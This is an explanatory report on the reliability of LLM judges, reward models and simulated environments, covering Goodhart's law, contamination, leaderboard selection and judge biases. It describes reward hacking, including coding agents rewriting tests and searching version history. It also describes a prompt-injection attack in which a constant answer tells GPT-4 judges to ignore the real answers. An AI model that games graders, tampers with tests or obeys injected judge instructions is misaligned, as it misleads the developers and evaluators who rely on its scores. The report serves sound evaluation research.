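# Reliability of LLM judges and simulated environments as evaluation and reward signals

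## What are LLM judges and simulated environments, and what does it mean to game them?

An LLM judge, also called a grader or autograder, is a language model that scores another model's output or picks the better of two outputs. A simulated environment is an artificial setting in which a model acts and then receives a score. It may be a sandboxed computer or a mock shop with a product database, where a second language model, called the user simulator, often plays the customer.

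Evaluators use judges and environments to measure finished models. Developers also use them in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model makes attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward behaviour more likely. The model being trained is called the policy.

Gaming a judge or an environment means scoring highly in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the intended task. In training, this is usually called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, gives the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and may hide things in the wrong cabinets. Gaming does not require an intention to cheat. NIST, the US standards institute, said in November 2025 that the validity of a measurement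 depends on whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

### Where the tasks come from, and what grades them

Any test combines two choices that people tend to conflate. One is the source of the tasks, which can be a fixed published set, a supply of new tasks, or an interactive environment that changes as the model acts. The other is the grader, which can be an answer key, a program, a model or people.

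The classic fixed benchmark pairs a published set of questions with an answer key. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the test now known as MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources such as practice exams. Hendrycks and colleagues settled for multiple choice partly because free text is notoriously hard to grade and had no standard metric.

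Code offers a way around this because a program can check it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 tasks from GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report bugs. The model receives a codebase and a bug report or feature request, and writes a change. A program then applies the change and runs the project's unit tests, which check that the code behaves as it should. At least one test must go from failing to passing, and a median of 51 other tests per task check that the change broke nothing else.

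*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, for tasks that unit tests can't grade. One question asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 graded the answers, and its verdicts matched people's more than 80% of the time. The paper's second test, Chatbot Arena, has no set questions. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes.

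*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service environment. An agent (a model that acts through software tools) talks to a user simulator and can look up or change records in a database, subject to a written company policy. In one task, the simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer will take whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each option would save. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct end state and whether the agent's messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

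| Test | Source of tasks | What the model does | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Fixed, 15,908 questions | Picks a letter | Answer key |
| SWE-bench | Fixed, 2,294 coding tasks | Edits a codebase | Program (unit tests) |
| MT-Bench | Fixed, 80 questions with follow-ups | Writes answers | Model |
| Chatbot Arena | Fresh, from visitors | Converses | People |
| τ-bench | Fixed, 165 scenarios in an interactive world | Converses and uses tools | Program (database check) |

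Chatbot Arena is the only one of these tests that isn't fixed. In τ-bench, the simulated customer phrases things differently on every run, but the 165 scenarios and their correct outcomes are published. Many environments are fixed benchmarks in this sense, so an interactive test is not necessarily a fresh one. A list of problems can also become an environment. SWE-bench began as such a list, but an agent with a command line can explore parts of the codebase that the test's designers overlooked. NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified, a popular version of the test, found agents searching the project's version history for information about its future state.

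A verifier is any program, set of unit tests or model that decides whether a task was done. Its decision is less certain than the name suggests. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent in τ-bench can violate company policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still earn full reward, because the database looks the same either way.

### Forms of judging

Zheng and colleagues distinguish three ways to use an LLM judge. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In reference-guided grading, it also receives a model solution. They found reference-guided grading useful for mathematics, where seeing a wrong answer could mislead GPT-4 even on a problem it could solve alone. Pairwise comparison detects finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number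 of models. Single-answer grading requires fewer judgments but is less stable, because absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise rankings when a different model is the judge.

A rubric, now common in training, breaks the verdict into criteria that the judge checks one by one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces prompts that ask a language model to write the rubric as well. One prompt requires each criterion to test a single thing, be as objective as possible and carry a weight from 1 to 10.

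All of these are prompted judges. The developer writes a prompt telling a general-purpose language model what to look for, and edits the prompt to change the standard. The MT-Bench prompt includes instructions to be impartial, explain the comparison, ignore the order and length of the answers, and finish with a letter for the winner.

A reward model works differently. It usually starts as a language model too, but developers replace its text output with a single number and train it on pairs of answers in which people, or another model, marked the one they preferred. Lambert gives the standard formula for the probability that answer A beats answer B:

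P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. A one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the model so that these differences fit the recorded preferences as closely as possible. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, notes that a reward model scores each response independently, whereas a pairwise judge is given both together. The reward model also gives no reasons for its scores, which makes it harder to tell which features of a response raise its score.

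### How a score becomes a reward

A popular way to train on such scores is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of answers. The grader scores them all, and the algorithm turns each score into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes that answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. An older method, PPO, needed an extra network about as large as the policy to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how much one update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and it penalizes the model for moving away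 from a reference copy.

The original work scored 64 answers per question with a reward model. Many later projects use a right-or-wrong verifier instead. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, gives a reward of 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference and 0 for any other answer.

If a verifier accepts two of eight answers to a maths problem, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. An accepted answer gets 1.73 even if it is wrong and passed because of a flaw in the verifier. If that wrong answer is the only one accepted, the mean drops to 0.125 and its advantage rises to 2.65, the largest value possible in a group of eight. The algorithm therefore reinforces a trick most strongly when it works once on a question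 where every honest attempt fails.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge that gives marks out of ten. If it is two marks too generous to every answer, the error cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean, but errors that differ between answers remain. If one answer scores 7.1 and seven others score 7.0, the first receives an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct one, even if the judge gave it the extra tenth of a mark only for a confident tone. Lambert discusses a proposal by Liu and colleagues to drop the division by the standard deviation, which would shrink that advantage. It would also put less weight on hard questions that only one or two attempts get right, and the model may have the most to learn from those.

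In a simulated environment, an agent usually receives one reward, after its whole run of actions. Basic GRPO then gives every part of the model's output the same advantage. If an agent repairs half a bug, tampers with a test and passes, training reinforces both the repair and the tampering.

### Goodhart's law

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

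Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The measure equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for errors that raise it. If a noisy judge scores a hundred answers and we keep the top one, that answer is probably good, but its score is probably too high. Gao and colleagues calculate the size of this effect when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The share of any gain in score that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is the mildest of the four kinds of Goodhart effect because quality still rises with the score.

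Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range of the judge's training data, where the patterns it learned may no longer hold. Suppose longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy then produces answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues saw policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better, and they suspect this mechanism caused most of the drops in true quality they measured. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can come abruptly as optimisation gets stronger.

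Causal Goodhart can involve the same feature, answer length, but with a different flaw. Suppose length doesn't itself improve answers, but informative answers tend to be both long and good. A judge that relies on this correlation will do well on ordinary answers, but a developer who instructs the model to write more will get padding. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who changes the grades in the register, which doesn't change how much the students have learned.

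Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that has its own goals and responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In a simulated environment, the counterpart is a coding agent that rewrites the tests meant to check its work. NIST cites evaluators at the research group METR who have watched models do this. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for such strategies. Manheim and Garrabrant define an agent's goal under an incentive as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. Reinforcement learning on a judge's score comes close to literally adding that metric to the policy's goal, so the adversarial mechanism is hard to distinguish from the other three in a trained policy. A policy can find a trick by chance, and reinforcement then makes it use the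 trick regularly.

### Three levels of pressure

The damage a flaw does depends on how strongly developers optimize for the score. The lightest use is when a developer finishes a model, runs the judge once and publishes the result. The score may be wrong, but the model hasn't been optimized to exploit the judge's mistakes. The agreement rate that Zheng and colleagues measured for GPT-4 is an example, because none of the models it judged had been trained against it.

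Selecting models by a judge's scores puts more pressure on the judge than reporting the scores does. A developer who releases whichever of twenty versions of a model the judge likes best will pick up some of the judge's errors along with real quality. Public leaderboards tend to turn reporting into selection, since everyone who submits can try several versions first. Still, selection can only choose among things that already exist. Gao and colleagues studied a similar case, in which a reward model picks the best of n answers from the same model. They measured how far the chosen answers had moved from the model's usual output by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for a thousand answers and about 10 for sixty thousand, so generating sixty times as many answers less than doubles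 the distance.

Training has no such limit, because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have already changed. In the same experiments, with no explicit penalty on distance, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across the two methods, so the figures do not show that training is worse by a fixed factor. Still, selection can exploit a judge's blind spot only if an existing answer happens to fall into it, while training makes the policy produce more such answers once one has earned a reward.

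## Do judged tests escape the problems of fixed benchmarks?

One argument for LLM judges and live voting is that fixed benchmarks become less reliable over time. Their questions, and often their answers, are on the public web, where developers collect training data. A model may therefore have been trained on the test material, a problem called contamination.

### How fixed benchmarks wear out

GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school maths word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a new version, GSM1k, to find out how much of language models' success on GSM8K came from leaked questions. The researchers had people write new problems without help from language models, threw out any on which a second person reached a different answer, and kept 1,205. People asked to pick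 the one new problem out of five did so 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones, so the new set wasn't harder.

Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. Models with a bigger drop also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that they had memorised some of it, though the correlation was moderate (r² = 0.36). The best models of 2024 barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models had also seen the questions but could solve new ones anyway. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so the leak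 exaggerated an ability that the models did have.

Coding tests have leaked as well. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after engineers screened a larger set for unfair ones. Developers routinely reported scores on it when announcing new models, but OpenAI stopped doing so in February 2026 and advised others to stop too. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Google's model could do so when given only a task's ID number.

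This proves exposure but doesn't measure how many points it added. One clue is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model named the parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it.

SWE-bench Verified was also close to saturation, the point at which the best scores are too tightly grouped near the top to separate good models from better ones. The leading score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Flawed tasks accounted for part of the ceiling. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests required code details that the task description did not specify. A model that failed all 82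 but solved the rest of the benchmark's 500 tasks would score about 84%.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since withdrawn that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If only 70% are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that an incomplete fix can pass. On others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it.

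Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without any leak. Bean, Kearns and colleagues point out in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) that when a whole field works to raise one score, it keeps the techniques that suit that test. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this in several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard that used GSM8K. Many of them did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

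Many benchmarks have weaknesses from the start, before contamination or saturation sets in. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to judge whether each measures what it is supposed to measure (construct validity). Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that it does. Among papers that defined the ability they were testing, 47.8% used a contested definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and only 16% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Agreement between reviewers was moderate, so the percentages are approximate.

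Only 17.1% of these benchmarks used an LLM judge, and 3.1% used nothing else. Changing the grader would not fix most of the faults the review found. Having a model grade the answers does not clarify a vague definition of "reasoning" or make a set of questions chosen for convenience representative.

### The hope behind judged tests

Judges remove the need for multiple-choice questions, which Bean and colleagues describe as easy to score but open to gaming and rarely like real use. A judge also needs no answer key, so a model has no list of correct letters to memorise.

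Chatbot Arena became popular partly because its prompts are fresh, so nobody can prepare for them in advance. The automatic benchmarks modelled on this kind of comparison lose that advantage. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 fixed instructions, and a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. Arena-Hard-Auto does the same with 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. Like MT-Bench, both benchmarks reuse the same questions, even though the answers are open-ended.

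### A constant answer that won

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a judge's approval depends on answering the question. The test used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to judge "null models", programs that return the same text for every prompt.

Constant answers containing praise for their own accuracy and completeness won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, but a constant answer that imitated the judge's instructions worked. In AlpacaEval, the judge reads one long text containing the question and two labelled answers. The successful answer included an instruction to ignore the answers above, followed by a fake question, "Output nothing", and two empty fake answers. If the judge mistook this for the real comparison, it had no basis for choosing between the two answers. GPT-4 tended to prefer whichever answer came first, so the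 attackers put their own label first. They also designed the text to work in the opposite order.

This handwritten version won 76.8% of comparisons after AlpacaEval's correction for answer length. Zheng, Pang and colleagues then added a string of near-gibberish to the front and improved it by random search, making small changes and keeping those that raised the judge's preference for the answer. With versions adapted to the other two benchmarks, the results were:

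| Benchmark | Best verified model before October 2024 | Constant answer |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-corrected win rate) | 57.5% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 82.6% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (mark out of 10) | 8.96 | 9.55 |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, a program that never reads the question tied with the best model, within the margin of error. The attackers assumed they couldn't see the benchmarks' prompts and tuned the string on questions from another dataset, so keeping the prompts secret, the usual remedy for contamination, would not have stopped them. Rewording the judge's instructions didn't stop them either. In a test with a small Llama 3 model as judge, strings tuned on paraphrased instructions still had a win rate of 92.1% on the official version. A filter for improbable text missed the handwritten attack.

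Anyone who read these answers would have rejected them at once, and an honest developer would not submit one. The experiment shows what a determined cheat could do to judges of that period, but it is little evidence of how much ordinary scores were inflated. But the same text also raised win rates when the attackers appended it to genuine answers, where a reader might be slower to notice it.

Arena-Hard-Auto has since moved to version 2.0, which has 500 new hard prompts, 250 creative-writing prompts, an option to control for style, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. Only the newer judges are relevant to the attack. The constant answer didn't depend on the prompts, and AlpacaEval's length correction had helped that answer because it was short.

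Chatbot Arena's team has also trained a reward model, a different kind of automatic scorer, on millions of its visitors' votes. Arena reports that the model predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5. Because it scores each answer separately, a policy has no rival answer or label to forge, though it may find other weaknesses in the model.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

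People vote at Chatbot Arena, so a forged prompt would have little effect there. The leaderboard's weakness was in how companies entered their models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some companies tested many anonymous versions of a model and could then publish the best score and keep the others private. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the same leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared in fewer comparisons than its competitors.

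Picking the highest of several noisy scores produces regressional Goodhart, the mildest of the mechanisms described earlier. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model in Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena uses essentially the same formula for votes as reward models use for preferences, and a 17-point lead on its scale means winning about 52% of votes. So many models have similar scores that a lead this small can move a model up several places. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model finished 38 points apart, with nine other models between them.

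Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, and this noise is why choosing the best copy raises the score. The two sides disagree about how large the gain is. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle this, because they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that both figures depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in after release.

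A rough calculation gives a figure between these. The margins for the identical copies were about ±20 points. If those are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would reduce this error. Arena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck, provided that the score isn't published until they are counted.

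Collecting new votes doesn't correct the score of a model that voters like for the wrong reasons. In April 2025, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. Such tuning would do no harm if voters' preferences matched quality, but the score measures only those preferences, so a company that optimises for them will get a high score even if they don't. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI engineer, grew suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far above the second-placed model but did worse in his own use. One person's impression is weak evidence, but tuning for voters' preferences would produce this kind of gap.

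Some prompts also repeat, even though the test is live. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. Companies with many models in the Arena collect more prompts, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. To measure how training on this data affects scores, they trained three copies of a small model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. The win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto, with GPT-4o as judge, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. MMLU scores were slightly lower with Arena data, at 64.4% and 65.9%, compared with 66.5% without it.

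Arena answered that Arena-Hard-Auto is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a model as judge, so the experiment doesn't directly test live voting. Singh and colleagues had relied on the benchmark's 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The flat MMLU scores are also hard to interpret, because multiple-choice knowledge questions wouldn't detect a real improvement in conversation. The experiment does establish that training on similar prompts strongly affects scores on a fixed test with an LLM judge, even though the test has no answer key.

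Arena has tightened some of its rules since then. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), a model tested before release keeps a "preliminary" score until enough new votes arrive, and retired models appear on a public list. Companies may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked that every score be published permanently and that private versions be limited, for example to three at a time.

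### Do rankings survive when scores don't?

In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, argues that a ranking of models can be informative even when their absolute scores are not. If contamination adds five points to every model's score, for instance, the order stays the same. The argument is weaker when contamination raises some scores more than others. On GSM8K, a model that had gained 6% from leaked questions could overtake a slightly better one that had gained nothing.

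There is some evidence that judged tests rank models more consistently than they score them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had LLM judges rate answers from Arena-Hard-Auto on five criteria, including correctness and style. When a judge rated the criteria one at a time instead of all together, the raw scores changed a great deal but the order of the models held.

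A stable ranking can still be wrong, for example if the judge consistently rewards polish. The judges' scores on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished correctness from style. Feuer and colleagues also found that these scores often explained little of the judges' overall verdicts, leaving between 26% and 90% of the variation unexplained, depending on the judge. Converting the verdicts into chess-style ratings, as Arena-Hard-Auto does, hid almost all of that unexplained variation. The conversion forces the models into a single order even if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

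Another problem with live tests is that the questions change while old results stay in the calculation. Russian prompts went from 1% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In a simulation with four invented models, Singh and colleagues changed the mix of tasks halfway through and retired one model at that point. The final ranking differed from the one with all four models active throughout, because the retired model was never tested on the new tasks. The researchers chose the win rates, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

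Hardt's argument carries over best to errors that affect all models about equally, such as a judge that scores every model too high. Memorisation can affect models almost equally when every leading developer trains on the same public web. But exploiting a grader raises only the scores of the models that do it, so it can change the ranking as well as the scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, null models ranked first, above the best verified model. A judged test leaves less to memorise, but it adds a grader that entrants can learn to exploit.

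## How accurate are LLM judges, and what biases them?

How much an entrant can gain by exploiting a judge depends on how often the judge is wrong and whether its mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent preference, such as one for long answers, keeps skewing the results, and anyone who notices it can exploit it.

### What 80% agreement means

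The best-known evidence for LLM judges is still the 2023 MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues. GPT-4 agreed with expert labellers, mostly graduate students, on 85% of the comparisons in which both named a winner, while the labellers agreed with each other on 81%. With ties counted, the figures dropped to 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with people was about 70% when the models being compared were similar in strength and close to 100% when one was far better, so a judge can look more accurate because the testers chose easy pairs.

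Raw agreement also flatters a judge because two raters who ignore the answers entirely will still agree some of the time. Suppose a judge and a person each label 75% of answers "good" and 25% "bad", and they agree on 80% of the answers. If both had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, both would say "good" for 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of answers and "bad" for 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25%. They would therefore agree on 62.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

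κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.47. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If the two labels had been equally common, chance agreement would have been 50%, and 80% agreement would have given a κ of 0.60.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, applied this correction to 21 judges from nine providers, which made about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, the judges matched people's choices 79–85% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement (κ) was only 0.38–0.51. For every judge, including the newest, κ was 34 to 41 points lower than the raw agreement rate.

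Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, explains only roughly half of it. The rest comes from disagreement about which answers are equally good, because their raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while κ includes them. With three labels and the chance agreement of about one third that they assume, 85% raw agreement would give a κ of 0.78. The κ of about 0.48 that they report implies raw agreement of around 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found with ties counted.

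The other two benchmarks were JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On JudgeBench, κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and on RewardBench from 0.62 to 0.90. The table shows six of the judges. Repeatability is the judge's agreement with itself over several runs, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows how far the judge's choices between the two positions were from an even split.

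| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench, without ties | κ on MT-Bench | κ on JudgeBench | Repeatability on MT-Bench | Lean towards one position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 5.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 8.3 points |
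| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 19.2 points |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and near the bottom on JudgeBench, a fall that Norman and colleagues give as 14 places in some passages and 15 in others. Its high rank on MT-Bench meant little, since neighbouring judges there were less than one point of κ apart on average. But the two benchmarks also test different things, and a judge can share people's tastes without being able to tell which answer to a hard maths problem is correct. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, OpenAI's main models rose from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but hardly changed on MT-Bench, where people disagree so much among themselves that no judge could match them all. The researchers also switched off or limited the reasoning of several models, which may have made some judges look worse than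 they are in normal use.

Agreement with ordinary users is lower still. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compare answers in 4,000 Chatbot Arena conversations that already had a visitor's vote. The median κ was 0.22 and the highest was 0.30. The set-up explains part of this low agreement. Han and Kim excluded conversations in which the visitor had voted for a tie, but they showed each judge the answers in both orders and recorded a tie unless the same answer won both times. These ties made up 12–22% of each judge's results, and all of them counted as disagreements. A single visitor's vote is also a noisy measure to compare judges against. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena's own team in which the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time even when twelve judges all chose the same answer. Voters may be careless, or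 the judges may share a taste that voters don't, and one vote per conversation isn't enough to tell which.

Averaging removes much of this noise. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a κ of only 0.27, yet it agreed with the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems where the votes showed a clear winner. That is good enough for many leaderboards but less reassuring for reinforcement learning, which rewards each answer separately.

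Judges can do better on narrow questions. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges checked replies to users who show signs of psychosis against seven specific criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Their κ with the human consensus was between 0.56 and 0.75. Results for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, so an overall figure can hide a criterion that a judge handles badly.

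### Asking the same judge again

A judge may also give different verdicts when it repeats the same comparison. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on that task. The rate was low for most tasks, with a median of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but it exceeded 20% on eight tasks per judge and reached 56% on one.

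This test was deliberately hard. Both answers averaged more than 9 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately, so they were often close in quality. Yagubyan also used a setting that makes a model's output more random and shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, so position probably caused some of the flips. The majority verdict from 11 repeats matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average. Taking a majority makes the result repeatable, but it won't correct a judge that usually prefers the worse answer.

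Norman and colleagues found the clearest cases of consistent but biased judges. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges they tested for consistency, but it also had the strongest lean towards one position, choosing it in about 69% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. If the tester didn't shuffle the pairs and the better answer always came first, that judge would also be right every time, but its κ would be zero.

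### Judges that miss bad answers

An average can also hide a difference between how often judges reject good work and how often they accept bad work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged all the feedback. Human experts had also labelled each comment from six of the models as valid or invalid. Invalid comments suggested a wrong fix or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

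Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, so their false-positive rate (the share of bad outputs that a judge accepts) was above 75%. Even a majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

Overall accuracy hides how poorly judges catch invalid comments, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid comments and catches 25% of invalid ones is right 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 90.7% of the time, while a program that approves everything would score 92.5%. Kappa shows the problem better, at only 0.24 for the judge and zero for the program. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its accuracy on this mix would be about 82%, so a developer choosing by accuracy would prefer the program that approves everything.

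A judge like this also makes models look more alike than they are. If the share of valid comments falls from 95% to 85%, the share the judge approves falls only from about 95% to 93%. A developer who knows both error rates can correct the average, but still won't know which of the approved comments are bad.

The asymmetry is more serious in training. If the judge accepts a bad answer, training reinforces that answer, whereas if it rejects a good one, the policy only loses a useful example. The share of bad outputs can therefore grow, which makes the judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs a poor guide to its accuracy during training. Jain and colleagues studied a single task with models from 2025 or earlier, so the 25% figure may not apply to other tasks or newer models, but the calculation applies wherever bad outputs are rare in the test data.

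### Telling a bias from a mistake

A judge can prefer a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this an error and keep "bias" for verdicts that change with something irrelevant to the task. They point out that earlier work often mixed the two. For example, the 2024 paper *Justice or Prejudice?* counted failure to notice a fallacy as a bias in its CALM framework.

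Zhou and colleagues took pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. For most biases, a language model then rewrote the pair so that the worse answer gained an irrelevant attraction, such as a made-up citation, and the better answer lost it. They measured how often a judge that had picked the better answer switched to the worse one. For position, they only swapped the order. Some of their results, as the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong:

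| Judge | Length | Cited authority | Attractive formatting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 12.9 | 22.4 | 45.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 9.1 |
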